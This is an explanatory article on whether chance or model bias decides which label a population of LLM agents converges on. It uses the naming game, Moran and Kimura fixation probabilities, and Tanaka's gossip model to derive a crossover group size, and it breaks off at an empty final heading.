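# Chance and bias in populations of AI agents: which one decides what a group settles on

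## Background: how groups of agents settle on a shared choice

AI agents that work together have to agree on many things that have no right answer, such as the name of a variable, the format of a date, or which of two equally good plans to follow. They often reach agreement without a leader or a vote, through repeated interaction. Research on how this happens combines experiments on language models with older theory from population genetics and statistical physics, and much of it concerns how the size of the group affects the outcome. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had eight copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o settle on a label for an object, either "Dog" or "Cat", and different runs ended on different labels. With 800 copies, "Cat" won each time.

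The model was the same in both experiments. Tanaka's explanation is that GPT-4o has a slight bias towards "Cat", that chance outweighs this bias in a group of eight, and that in a group of 800 the chance effects average out, so the bias determines the group's choice.

### Conventions

In this field, an agent is a language model that chooses and sends messages and has its own memory of past interactions. Hundreds of agents can be copies of one model, differing only in what each has seen so far. A convention is a choice that is useful because others make it too, when several options would work equally well, such as which side of the road to drive on. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes another example, from the economist Peyton Young's work on sharecropping in over 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms,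 but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

Agreement alone does not show that a group has formed a convention. If all the animals in a dry landscape drink at the same water hole, the landscape explains it, and no animal needs to care what the others do. Anagnou and Salge therefore propose, as one test, running a system many times from similar starting conditions. If every run ends in the same place, the group's own history did not determine the outcome. Tanaka's groups of eight pass this test and the groups of 800 fail it, even though "Dog" and "Cat" would work as well for a large group as for a small one. So whether the same model playing the same game appears to form arbitrary conventions can depend on the size of the group.

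### How an agent picks a word

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, kept the temperature above zero, as in most deployed systems, so two agents with identical memories could still give different answers.

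The text in an agent's memory changes the probabilities of what it produces next, even though the model's weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. The shift can be very large. Ashery and colleagues asked Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 10,000 times to choose between the names Q and M with an empty memory, and it chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a fair coin. After one remembered exchange in which the agent and its partner had both said Q, the probability of Q was 99.7%. If the agent had said Q and its partner M, the probability of Q was 4.9%. An agent's policy is a table of such probabilities, with a row for every memory the agent might have.

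In ordinary use, the examples come from outside, for instance from a person who writes a prompt. In a group, each agent's examples are the random draws of the other agents. Tanaka calls this loop mutual in-context learning. A word that one agent produced by chance enters another agent's memory, where it looks the same as a word chosen for a reason. The second agent then becomes more likely to use the word and pass it on. Models may even exaggerate the patterns in their memory. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that language models tend to assert whichever option holds the majority in their memory, and that larger models do so more strongly.

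### The naming game

Most of the experiments use the naming game, in which paired agents repeatedly pick a name for the same thing and remember the outcome. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007), a review, traces the game to a 1995 paper by the AI researcher Luc Steels on how artificial agents could build up a vocabulary without anyone designing it.

*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) introduced the version that physicists took up. Each of N agents starts with an empty list of words. At every step, the program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that word, the exchange counts as a success and both agents delete every other word they hold. If not, the hearer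 adds the word to its list. The agents keep no record of which words have succeeded.

These rules guarantee that the group eventually agrees. From any state of the group there is some chance, however small, that one agent will speak twice to each of the N − 1 others and use the same word every time. After those 2(N − 1) exchanges everybody holds only that word, and no further exchange can change anything. Because this chance recurs for ever, such a sequence must eventually occur. This proof can't be used to predict which word will win, because the rules treat all words alike. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, meaning that each run ends with a single option even though the rules favour none.

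In experiments with language models, a text memory replaces each agent's list of words, and agents choose from a short menu instead of inventing words. In the version by Ashery and colleagues, two agents choose at the same time. Each gains 100 points if they match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt shows each agent its own and its partners' choices from the last few rounds, which rounds succeeded, and the running score. It doesn't mention a wider group, so any agreement beyond a pair is a by-product of agents trying to match their partners. The experimenters also shuffle the menu each time, because a model might otherwise favour the first item. Tanaka's version has no points. One agent speaks, and only the listener updates its memory, recording what it heard.

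In all these versions, every pair of agents is equally likely to meet, which makes the group well-mixed. The population size, N, is the number of agents that can influence one another, directly or through other agents.

### A game with four agents

A game small enough to follow by hand shows how a random choice can lead to full agreement. Four agents choose between labels A and B, under listener-only rules like Tanaka's. Each agent remembers the last two labels it heard. It says A with a probability equal to the share of A's in its memory, where an empty slot counts as half an A and half a B. At the start all the slots are empty, so no agent prefers either label and each says A with probability 50%.

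In the run below, the last column gives the probability of saying A, averaged over the four agents, after each exchange.

| Exchange | Speaker and listener | Speaker's chance of saying A | Label said | Listener's memory afterwards | Group average for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 50% | A | A, empty | 56% |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 75% | A | A, empty | 63% |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 50% | B | B, empty | 56% |
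| 4 | 3 to 4 | 75% | A | A, empty | 63% |
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 75% | A | A, A | 69% |
| 6 | 2 to 1 | 100% | A | B, A | 75% |
| 7 | 2 to 4 | 100% | A | A, A | 81% |
| 8 | 4 to 3 | 100% | A | A, A | 88% |
| 9 | 3 to 1 | 100% | A | A, A | 100% |

Agent 1's choice in the first exchange is a coin toss. It comes up A, so agent 2 now says A three times out of four instead of two. Had the toss come up B, agent 2 would have said A only one time in four. Agent 2 speaks next and says A, which agent 3 takes as evidence, although it rests only on agent 1's toss. In exchange 3 a new toss comes up B and pulls the group back. Agent 1, which started the run of A's, leans towards B in the middle of the game. By exchange 5 one agent has heard only A and can now say only A. B could still win at that point if agent 1 spoke often enough, but agent 1 doesn't speak again. After four more exchanges every memory holds A,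 A, so B can never return.

Given who met whom, the five uncertain draws had about a 10.5% probability of coming out exactly this way. The same sequence with A and B swapped is equally likely, so over many runs each will win half the time, though every run will still end unanimous. Someone who arrived after exchange 9 would find four agents completely certain of A, each with a memory that supports it. Their certainty comes from a few random draws, not from the merits of A.

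Real models don't follow this simple rule. The Llama agent above went from even odds to near certainty after one exchange, while the toy agent needs two. But both agents draw from memory, and remembering each draw shifts the odds of later ones.

### Drift, selection and two kinds of bias

Population geneticists worked out the theory of such loops long before language models existed. In a finite population, the genes of one generation are a random sample of the genes of the last. Even a variant that makes no difference to survival will become more common or rarer, depending on who happens to leave offspring, until it has either vanished or spread to everyone. Drift is the change in shares that comes from this random sampling alone. Selection is change that comes from a systematic advantage of one option over another. Fixation is the point at which every member of the population carries the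 same variant or, among agents, uses the same option. Researchers who run experiments on agents usually call this state consensus.

The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1968, and at book length in 1983, that drift accounts for most of the evolutionary change visible in molecules such as DNA and proteins. This neutral theory had a use even for biologists who doubted it, because it told them what to expect if selection were absent and so gave them something to test against. Tanaka carries the idea over to agents under the name memetic drift, with labels in place of genes. A group's agreement on a label is evidence of a bias, or of good collective judgement, only if drift alone would have been unlikely to produce it. (One warning about the vocabulary: in stochastic calculus "drift" means the systematic part of a random process, nearly the opposite of the geneticists' sense, and Tanaka's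 derivations use the word both ways.)

Bias needs measuring at two levels, the individual agent and the group. Individual bias is the preference an agent shows before it has interacted with anyone, measured by querying the model many times with an empty memory. Collective bias is the tendency of repeated group runs to end on one option more often than another. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) defines collective bias more narrowly, as the extra imbalance that interaction adds, but it too measures the share of runs each word wins. A group may exaggerate its members' leaning, develop a leaning that none of them showed alone, or settle on the word its members initially disfavoured.

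The size of a group should affect whether drift or selection decides what it settles on. Suppose every agent, whatever its memory, says A slightly more often than that memory warrants, enough to turn an even chance into 55%. In eight fair coin tosses, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 18 percentage points, which is enough to hide a five-point bias. In 800 tosses it typically differs by less than two points, so the same bias is easy to see. The bias also pushes the same way in every round, while chance deviations in one round often cancel those of the round before. A small group can settle on a choice because of an early accident, before the bias has had much effect, whereas a large group moves away from an even split more slowly, which gives the bias many rounds to act.

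### How large real groups are

Eight and 800 are both realistic numbers of agents. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offers a product in which a main agent splits a task among many helpers. Its *Agent Swarm* page lists a maximum of 300 sub-agents in parallel, a limit in place since April 2026. Lin, an engineer at the programming-tool company Cursor, describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* hundreds of agents working at once to build a web browser. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the system had run for a week without human intervention. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* describes software built to direct "many thousands of agents". Scientific work has reached a similar scale. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports on a search through DNA data that involved around 950 agents, according to Bassi (2026) in *Anthropic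 Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*.

Each of these head counts is at best an upper limit on N, the number of agents that can influence one another. Moonshot's sub-agents keep separate notes and report their main conclusions to the orchestrator, the agent in charge. If the orchestrator passes nothing back, 300 sub-agents act separately and no convention can form among them. If it passes one sub-agent's choice on to the rest, they do influence one another, though in a pattern very unlike random pairing.

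According to a summary of work by Flint and colleagues from NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, the group size at which the outcome became practically certain was as low as two agents for some combinations of model and word pair, and around ten thousand for others. A deployment of 300 or 950 agents could therefore be above or below that size, and the operator cannot tell which from the number of agents alone.

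Suppose a company tries out eight agents on a shared project, and they all adopt the same scheme for naming files. They may have settled on it by chance or because of a bias toward it, and you can't tell which from a single run. If it was chance, a second team of eight may adopt a different scheme, and the two teams will have trouble reading each other's work. If it was bias, new teams will keep adopting the same scheme, along with any fault it has. The result may also depend on the size of the group, since eight agents can settle on either of two schemes even when 800 would settle on the same one every time.

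## The basic calculation: fixation probabilities

An option's fixation probability is the chance that everyone in a group ends up with it. Population genetics has a standard way to calculate this from the option's starting number of copies, its advantage over its rivals and the size of the population. The method applies to groups of eight, like Tanaka's small groups, as well as groups of 800.

### The Moran process

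The simplest model with an exact answer is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran published in 1958. It describes a population of N individuals, each of type A or type B. Every step has the same three parts:

1. The process picks one individual and copies it.
2. It picks one individual at random to remove, possibly the one it has just copied.
3. The copy takes the empty place, so the population still has N members.

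Any advantage one type has takes effect when the process picks whom to copy. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, suggest picturing a roulette wheel on which each individual has a field as wide as its fitness. If each B's field has width 1, each A's field has width r, the relative fitness of A. When r is 1, the model is neutral and all change is drift.

In a population of ten, with five of each type and r = 1.01, the wheel is 1% more likely to land on any given A than on any given B. It picks an A with probability 5.05/10.05, or 50.25%. The number of A's rises by one if the copy is an A and the removed individual is a B, which happens in 25.12% of steps. It falls by one in 24.88% of steps and otherwise stays the same. This difference is too small to detect by watching a few dozen steps.

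With j A's in the population, the general probabilities are:

- rise by one: rj/(rj + N − j) × (N − j)/N
- fall by one: (N − j)/(rj + N − j) × j/N

Dividing the second by the first leaves 1/r, so rises are r times as common as falls, whatever the current mixture. The count moves up or down one step at a time until it reaches 0 or N. It stops there because nothing in the model can bring back a type that has died out.

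### When no option has an advantage

In the neutral case, the number of A's is equally likely to rise or fall at every step, so the average change is zero. If the population starts with i A's, the expected number is still i after any number of steps. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Every run nevertheless ends at 0 or N. Let φ be the probability of ending at N. The average final count is then φ × N + (1 − φ) × 0, or φN. Since the average never moves from i, φN must equal i, so an option's chance of winning, φ = i/N, is its starting share. *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs* (Keller and Uğurlu, 2024) gives the proof in this form. The only technical step is the optional stopping theorem, which guarantees that the average is still i when a run stops, even though runs stop at different times.

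The lecture notes *Mathematical Population Genetics* (Ewens, 2006) give another argument that needs no algebra. Eventually, every member of the population will descend from a single original member. If no option has an advantage, each original member is equally likely to be that ancestor, so the chance that the ancestor was an A is the share of A's at the start. The argument also works for more than two options. If K options start with equal shares, each wins with probability 1/K.

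This result doesn't depend on the size of the population, but the time the process takes does. From an even split, Ewens's approximation for the average time to fixation is N² × ln 2 steps, or about 69 steps for ten individuals, 6,900 for 100 and 690,000 for 1,000. Clark (2020), in *Drift, finite populations, and language change*, ran the neutral process fifteen times at each of these sizes, for 1,000 steps a run. The populations of ten quickly became uniform. Among those of 100, the share of A's had reached about 90% in some runs and dropped to about 20% in others, while the shares in the populations of 1,000 had spread out much less. These largest populations had run for only a small fraction of the time that fixation needs, so an observer might mistake them for stable mixtures.

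Clark also shows a neutral run with 200 individuals in which one type spreads along a smooth S-shaped curve like those selection produces. The shape of a single takeover is therefore poor evidence that the winning type had an advantage.

### When one option has an advantage

If r is greater than 1, the number of A's tends to rise, so its average is no longer constant. The proof can be rescued by following a different quantity, r^(−j), where j is again the number of A's. A rise divides this quantity by r and a fall multiplies it by r. Rises are r times as common as falls, so when the count changes, it rises with probability r/(1 + r) and falls with probability 1/(1 + r). The average multiplier is

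r/(1 + r) × 1/r + 1/(1 + r) × r = 1

and r^(−j) is a martingale. It starts at r^(−i). It ends at r^(−N) if A wins and at r^0, which is 1, if A dies out. Setting the starting value equal to the average final value gives r^(−i) = φ × r^(−N) + (1 − φ), and therefore

φ = (1 − r^(−i)) / (1 − r^(−N))

As r approaches 1, this approaches the neutral answer, i/N. When A starts with exactly half the population, it simplifies to 1/(1 + r^(−N/2)).

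The formula assumes that the advantage is the same at every mixture. Traulsen and Hauert derive a more general one for when the advantage varies, for instance because an option becomes more attractive as it becomes more common. If γ_j is the chance that the number of A's falls from j divided by the chance that it rises from j, then φ is the sum of the first i terms of the series 1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + …, divided by the sum of its first N terms. When every γ_j is 1/r, this reduces to the formula above.

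The table applies the simpler formula to an advantage of 1%, or r = 1.01.

| Population size | Chance of winning from half the population | Chance of winning from a single copy | Chance for a single copy with no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.622 | 0.0157 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.0099 | 0.001 |

When half the population starts with the favoured option, that option wins only slightly more than half the time in a population of ten, but loses only about once in 150 runs in a population of 1,000. The advantage in each act of copying is the same in both cases.

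### Why size and advantage work as a product

Moran's model has one particular rule for reproduction. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, found a formula that covers many rules at once. It treats the share of an option, x, as a quantity that changes continuously, and it needs only the mean M and the variance V of that change per generation. An option with starting share p wins with probability

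u(p) = ∫₀ᵖ G(x) dx / ∫₀¹ G(x) dx, where G(x) = exp(−∫ (2M/V) dx)

Kimura's simplest case is a gene with a constant advantage s in a population of N animals, each carrying two copies of the gene. Selection changes the share by s × x(1 − x) per generation on average, and the variance from random sampling is x(1 − x)/(2N). Both are largest in an evenly mixed population and shrink as it nears unanimity. The factor x(1 − x) cancels, so 2M/V is 4Ns at every mixture, and

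u(p) = (1 − e^(−4Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

The number in front of Ns depends on how the population reproduces. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses 2Ns instead of 4Ns for organisms with one copy of each gene. The 2Ns version assumes the Wright–Fisher process, in which a random sample of the old generation replaces the whole population at once. In the Moran process, with r = 1 + s and s small, the exponent is close to Ns. N steps of the Moran process replace as many individuals as one Wright–Fisher generation but produce twice the variance, since some individuals leave many copies before their removal and others leave none. The study also starts each new variant at a share of one half, so a neutral variant wins 50% of the time, as in the second column of the table.

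In all these versions, N and s enter the result only as a product. This is because drift alone takes a number of generations roughly proportional to N to bring a mixed population to unanimity, while selection shifts the share by an amount proportional to s in each generation. Over the time drift needs, selection therefore shifts the share by an amount proportional to N × s. Chance usually decides the outcome if this product is much smaller than 1, and the advantage does if it is much larger.

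Very different populations can therefore give almost the same odds. From an even split in the Moran process, an option with a 10% advantage wins with probability 0.992 among 100 individuals, and one with a 0.1% advantage wins with probability 0.993 among 10,000. When Ns is small, the favoured option's chance is roughly p + (Ns/2) × p(1 − p), so doubling the population doubles its edge over a neutral option.

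Geneticists call a variant nearly neutral when it has a real advantage or disadvantage that is too small to matter much at the current population size. Tomoko Ohta developed this idea in a 1973 paper that extended Kimura's neutral theory to slightly harmful mutations (Sridhar, 2020, *Revisiting Ohta 1973*). *The Case for Junk DNA* gives the usual threshold, which is that a variant behaves as if it were neutral when its advantage or disadvantage is smaller than 1 divided by the population size. A variant with a 1% advantage or disadvantage therefore behaves as if it were neutral in populations smaller than about 100.

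Ohta's case shows how small populations can come to adopt something slightly worse. In the table, the less favoured option wins from an even split 49% of the time among ten individuals, 38% among 100 and 0.7% among 1,000. *A Nearly Neutral Model of Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection* describes the same effect across whole genomes, where a larger share of harmful mutations in smaller populations are weak enough for drift to carry some of them to fixation.

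### Why a good newcomer usually fails

In the table's third column, by contrast, the chance of taking over falls as the population grows. A single copy with a 1% advantage has a 10.5% chance in a population of ten but only a 1% chance in a population of 1,000. Relative to a neutral newcomer, though, it does far better in the larger population, where its chance is about ten times as high, compared with 1.05 times in the smaller one.

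It fails because a newcomer's success depends mostly on the first few changes in its number of copies. The first change takes it from one copy to two with probability 50.25%, or to zero with probability 49.75%. Almost half of all such newcomers disappear at that point, and many of the rest soon after. A larger population doesn't help, because an option with only a few copies is as exposed to chance in a population of a million as in a small one. In a large population the probability of success levels off at 1 − 1/r, which is close to s. Kimura gives about 2s for the populations in that paper, a result the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had reached in 1927.

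A favoured option is less likely to be lost early if it starts with more copies. In a large population, an option that starts with i copies takes over with probability close to 1 − r^(−i). For r = 1.01, about 70 copies give an even chance and about 300 give 95%. Those 300 copies are 30% of a population of 1,000 but only 0.03% of a population of a million, and the chance is about 95% in both cases.

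If a single copy repeatedly appears and dies out, 300 independent attempts also give a 95% chance that at least one reaches fixation. McCandlish and Stoltzfus, in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, describe a family of models built on this idea. These models calculate the rate of evolution by multiplying the rate at which new mutations arise by the probability that a new mutation reaches fixation. *Selection dramatically reduces effective population size in HIV-1 infection* gives an extreme example. In simulated virus populations of a million to a billion, mutation produced the favoured variant anew in almost every generation, so drift could not eliminate it.

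Reintroduction also helps the worse option, but much less. Traulsen and Hauert compare the chance that a single B takes over a population of A's with the chance that a single A takes over a population of B's. With a constant advantage, the ratio of the first chance to the second is r^(−(N − 1)). For r = 1.01, this ratio is 0.91 in a population of ten. If newcomers of both types appear rarely and equally often, that population will spend about 52% of its time as all A and 48% as all B. In a population of 1,000, the ratio is about 1 in 20,000, and the population will spend nearly all its time as all A, whichever type it started with.

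A favoured option therefore wins reliably in a large population only if it starts with enough copies or is reintroduced repeatedly. In a naming game where agents start with empty memories and choose from a short list, both labels are in use from the start, so the "from half" column applies. If 1,000 agents already share a date format and one agent tries a slightly better format, the newcomer's column fits better.

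### Effective population size

Real populations rarely reproduce as evenly as these models assume. To correct for this, the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the effective population size in 1931. It is the size of an ideal population, usually a Wright–Fisher one, that would drift as much as the real one does. *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size* gives the example of 1,000 individuals that drift like an ideal population of 100.

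The most common reason for a gap between the effective and actual population size is that some individuals leave many more copies than others. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* quotes Wright as saying that such differences can reduce the effective number "far below the actual number of parents". According to Ewens's notes, when everyone has the same prospects at the start of each generation, the effective size is (N − 1)/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of copies an individual leaves.

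Suppose that in each round a new random ten agents from a group of 100 broadcast their choices, and each broadcast replaces the choices of ten agents. An agent then leaves ten copies of its choice with probability 10% and none otherwise. The average number of copies is one and the variance is 9, so the effective size is 99/9, or 11. An advantage of 5% is well above the nearly neutral threshold for 100 individuals but below the threshold for 11.

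Fixed leaders can have a similar effect. Clark reports simulations, done with Steven Kimbrough, in which artificial speakers adjusted their vowels to those they heard. Giving extra weight to the utterances of a few influential speakers enormously increased the variation over time, because so many others were imitating them. The networks through which agents communicate require separate corrections, described later.

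Effective size replaces the head count only in calculating drift. A group of 1,000 that drifts like a group of 100 still has 1,000 members who might introduce something new. Even for drift, the effective size can depend on how it is defined. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* compares two common definitions, one based on shared ancestry and the other on the variance of the shares. They usually give the same value but can differ under conditions that arise in culture.

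### From genes to agents

Traulsen and Hauert note that the mathematics of reproduction can also describe imitation, in which individuals copy successful behaviour instead of inheriting it. In a group of AI agents, a message that changes the listener's choice corresponds to reproduction. The speaker's option gains a copy and the listener's old choice loses one, while the number of agents stays the same.

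The nearest thing to fitness is whatever makes an agent more likely to say an option, or another agent more likely to retain it after hearing it. This advantage need not reflect quality. A label may have an advantage because it was common in the model's training data or because it comes first in a list. When a large group reliably picks one option, the calculation supports the conclusion that the option spreads better, but not that it is the better choice.

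Mutation corresponds to an agent saying something that its recent experience gives it little reason to say. The Llama agent tested by Ashery and colleagues still had a 0.3% chance of saying M just after agreeing with its partner on Q. A menu in the prompt or a new agent with an empty memory can also bring back an option that has disappeared. The basic Moran process has no way to bring back a lost option, so its fixation is permanent, but a group of agents may leave a consensus it has reached.

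It is also unclear what to count as the population. Clark doubts that the right population size for a language is its number of speakers, and suggests that it depends more on how often people use a given form, since frequent words change more slowly than rare ones. Similarly, an agent that remembers many exchanges holds many copies of a label, and one new message replaces only a small fraction of them.

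The advantage may also vary from one round to the next. Kimura found that when s fluctuates at random for the whole population at once, a favoured gene can be lost even in a large population. In one example, the gene starts at 1% and its average advantage is a tenth of the variance of s. Its chance of fixation is only about 3%, however large the population, whereas a constant advantage would make fixation practically certain in a large enough one. Something similar could happen to agents if a change of task or prompt favoured one label in some rounds and its rival in others. Adding more agents averages out the luck of individual draws, but not a disturbance that affects all of them together.

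The analogy is weakest at the copying step. In the Moran process, a removed individual leaves nothing behind, but an agent that hears a message can keep part of its earlier belief. Tanaka represents this with an adaptation rate, α, the fraction of the way one message moves the listener's belief toward the label it hears. At α = 0.2, an agent that gave A a 50% chance will give it 60% after hearing A. At α = 1, the listener copies what it hears, and Tanaka proves that a label's chance of winning is then its average share of the agents' initial beliefs, as in the neutral Moran process.

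Weaker persuasion doesn't favour either label. A speaker says A as often as its own belief implies, and any two agents are equally likely to have either role, so the expected average belief stays constant at every α. But each message moves the average less, which weakens drift and lets a bias dominate in a smaller group. The crossover therefore depends on α as well as on the number of agents and the strength of the bias. The argument assumes that agents repeat options in proportion to their beliefs. If agents instead exaggerate the majority in their memory, a label with a 60% share will tend to gain ground even if nothing else favours it.

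## Working out the odds when agents copy one another's messages

In Tanaka's 2026 model, Quantized Simplex Gossip, random pairs of agents in a network exchange messages ("gossip"). Each agent's beliefs are a list of probabilities that add up to one, and the set of all such lists is called a "simplex". Agents send samples of their beliefs instead of the exact probabilities, which is what "quantized" means here, and they move only part of the way towards each message they hear. The model gives a formula for the crossover size, the group size around which the outcome changes from mostly chance to mostly bias.

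### The rules

Each of the N agents holds a belief, which gives a probability to each of K labels. Every interaction has three parts:

1. The model picks one agent at random as the speaker and another as the listener.
2. The speaker draws m labels at random, using its belief as the probabilities, and sends them. The number m is the message size.
3. The listener moves its belief a fraction α, the adaptation rate, towards the mixture of labels in the message. The speaker's belief doesn't change.

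If x is the listener's belief and y is the mixture in the message, the new belief is (1 − α)x + αy. With α = 0.2 and one-label messages, a listener that starts at 50% gives A a 68% chance after hearing it twice and 99.4% after hearing it twenty times, but the chance never reaches 100%. Tanaka proves that groups reach complete agreement, but the proof covers only α = 1, where the listener simply copies what it hears. At lower rates, one label still takes over in each simulation run.

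*Utterance Selection Model of Language Change*, by Baxter, Blythe and colleagues, had already described a similar model for human speech. In each conversation, a speaker produces T utterances sampled from the possible variants (different ways to say the same thing), and people's habits shift by a small amount λ. T corresponds to Tanaka's m, and λ to α. If nothing favours any variant, each one's chance of taking over equals its starting share, as in the neutral Moran process.

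The two models differ in what speakers learn from. In the model by Baxter and colleagues, both people in a conversation adjust, and each also learns from their own words, so a speaker who never listens to anyone will still drift towards a single variant. Speakers in Tanaka's model learn nothing from their own messages. An AI agent whose past output stays in its context may be closer to the Baxter model, and could become sure of a label partly by rereading its own messages.

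### Why samples break a tie

If speakers could send their whole belief, a group in which every agent starts at 50% A and 50% B would never change, because each listener would receive the mixture it already believes. Agents that start with different beliefs would converge on a common mixture, perhaps 55% A and 45% B. They would then agree about the probabilities, but each would still say A only 55% of the time.

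The speaker samples a single label, either A or B. Whichever it draws moves the listener away from 50% and breaks the tie.

Tanaka measures how far a group has moved from a tie with a quantity called polarization, U. Averaging the agents' beliefs gives a probability for each label, and U is the sum of the squares of these probabilities. With two labels, U is 0.5 at an even split and 1 at complete agreement. In a group of eight with α = 0.2, one message saying A raises the listener's probability of A from 50% to 60% and the group's average from 50% to 51.25%. This raises U from 0.5 to 0.5003. A message saying B would have raised U by the same amount.

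After the first message, some messages raise U and others lower it, but on average they raise it. Each message changes the group's average belief by α/N times the gap between the message and the listener's belief. U is a sum of squares, so its change has two parts. One is proportional to the change in the average belief and averages out to zero over the possible messages, because pushes towards A and towards B balance. The other is the square of that change, which can't be negative. The expected belief therefore stays the same while the expected polarization steadily rises.

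The gap between the message and the listener's belief has two sources. The speaker and listener may hold different beliefs, and the sampled labels may not match the speaker's belief. Whole-belief messages have only the first source. Tanaka's Theorem 1 shows that sending one sampled label adds a second term to the expected rise in U, and Theorem 2 extends this to messages of m labels. The added term is

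α²/(mN²) × (1 − the sum of the squared probabilities in the speaker's belief)

The factor α²/N² is the square of α/N, the fraction of the gap that reaches the group's average. Dividing by m accounts for the smaller sampling error of a longer message. With m = 2, for example, an undecided speaker sends one A and one B half the time, and such a message doesn't move an undecided listener. The expression in brackets measures the speaker's uncertainty. It is 0.5 for a speaker evenly split between two labels and zero for one that is certain, because its samples always match its belief.

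In a perfect tie, all the beliefs are identical, so sampling is the only source of change. U initially rises by α²/(mN²) × (1 − 1/K) per interaction. In Tanaka's simulations of 24 agents with ten labels and α = 0.5, the measured changes followed the predicted line.

### How long agreement takes

If the agents' beliefs stay close together, the speaker's uncertainty is about 1 − U. U then closes a fraction α²/(mN²) of its remaining distance to 1 in each interaction, so after t interactions

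U = 1 − (1 − U₀) × e^(−α²t/(mN²))

where U₀ is the starting value. Tanaka calls this the mean-field curve. It gives a typical time to agreement of about mN²/α² interactions. A round is N interactions, in which each agent listens once on average, so the time in rounds is about mN/α².

For eight agents with α = 0.2 and one-label messages, that is 1,600 interactions, or 200 rounds. For 800 agents it is 16 million interactions, or 20,000 rounds. *Language change in a multiple group society* (2013) reports that in the earlier speech model, the time until one variant dies out is also proportional to the square of the number of speakers.

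Halving α makes agreement take four times as long. So does sending four labels per message instead of one, because longer messages contain less of the sampling error that breaks the tie.

### Adding a weak bias

Tanaka adds a bias with a tilt, h, that multiplies a speaker's odds of saying A by e^h and leaves the listener's rule unchanged. With h = 0.02, a speaker whose belief in A is 50% says A 50.5% of the time. The effect is smaller when the belief is closer to 0% or 100%. A speaker at 90% says A about 90.2% of the time, and one at 100% always says A, with or without the tilt.

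For two labels, Kimura's formula turns this into a chance of winning, given the mean and variance of the change in A's share. Let p be the group's average probability for A, and suppose again that all agents hold roughly the same belief. For each interaction:

- The bias raises p by an average of (α/N) × h × p(1 − p).
- Sampling gives the change a variance of (α²/(mN²)) × p(1 − p).

Twice the first divided by the second is 2mNh/α, the same at every p. Tanaka writes Γ (gamma) for half of this, so

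Γ = mNh/α

and a label that starts with an average belief of p wins with probability (1 − e^(−2Γp)) / (1 − e^(−2Γ)). From an even start, this simplifies to

chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−Γ))

When Γ is much smaller than 1, the outcome is close to a coin toss, a regime called memetic drift. When Γ is much larger than 1, the favoured label nearly always wins. Γ equals 1 at the crossover size, N = α/(m|h|), where |h| is the strength of the tilt, whichever label it favours.

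With α = 0.2, m = 1 and h = 0.02, the crossover size is 10 agents. The favoured label wins 69% of the time in a group of eight (Γ = 0.8) and essentially always in a group of 800 (Γ = 80). Its chance of winning rises gradually between these sizes, from 73% at the crossover size to 90% at 22 agents and 99% at 46. An operator who sees a few runs of a ten-agent group end on different labels could easily conclude that there is no bias.

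The formula also reflects how fast each process works. In this example, the bias alone would take the group's average belief from 50% to 95% in about 740 rounds, regardless of group size. Sampling alone would bring U to a similar level in about 320 rounds with eight agents and 32,000 rounds with 800 agents, so chance tends to work faster than the bias in the small group and slower in the large one.

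By the same figures, a large group's bias takes time to appear. After 30 rounds, the average belief among the 800 agents would have moved only from 50% to about 53%. A deployment that stops there will look undecided, even though its outcome would be nearly certain if it kept running.

A bias this weak is also hard to detect in a single agent. Distinguishing 50.5% from 50% at two standard errors takes about 40,000 queries. The 50.8% that Ashery and colleagues measured for Llama in 10,000 queries is as consistent with a tilt of 0.032 as with a fair coin. In this model, with α = 0.2 and m = 1, such a tilt would put the crossover at about six agents and make the outcome practically certain among 50. Finding no bias in a single agent therefore doesn't establish that a large group's choice will be random.

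### The effect of message size

Larger messages make a bias more likely to decide the outcome. If each of the eight agents sends four sampled labels instead of one, Γ rises from 0.8 to 3.2 and the favoured label's chance of winning rises from 69% to 96%. The model and its bias are the same in both cases, but the larger messages are less affected by chance.

This gives whoever designs the system some control over the balance, though longer messages strengthen a harmful bias as much as a useful one.

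The theorem assumes that the m labels are independent draws. If an agent writes the same label four times because it has already settled on it, the message provides no more information than a single label would, so m is effectively 1.

### Why faster adaptation leaves more to chance

Agents that learn faster from one another spread a bias faster, but they increase the effects of chance even more. Doubling the learning rate α doubles the average push from the bias and quadruples the variance from sampling. The crossover size therefore doubles, from 10 agents at α = 0.2 to 20 at α = 0.4.

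A slow listener's belief combines many recent messages, so a later run of B's tends to offset a chance run of A's. A fast listener relies mostly on the last message or two, so when it speaks, it passes on the chance variation in those messages with little averaging. A group of fast listeners also agrees sooner, so the bias has less time to affect the outcome.

In Kimura's formula, mN/α replaces the population size. Eight agents with α = 0.2 and one-label messages have the same balance between chance and bias as a Wright–Fisher population of 40 individuals, each with one copy of each gene.

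### When agents become certain

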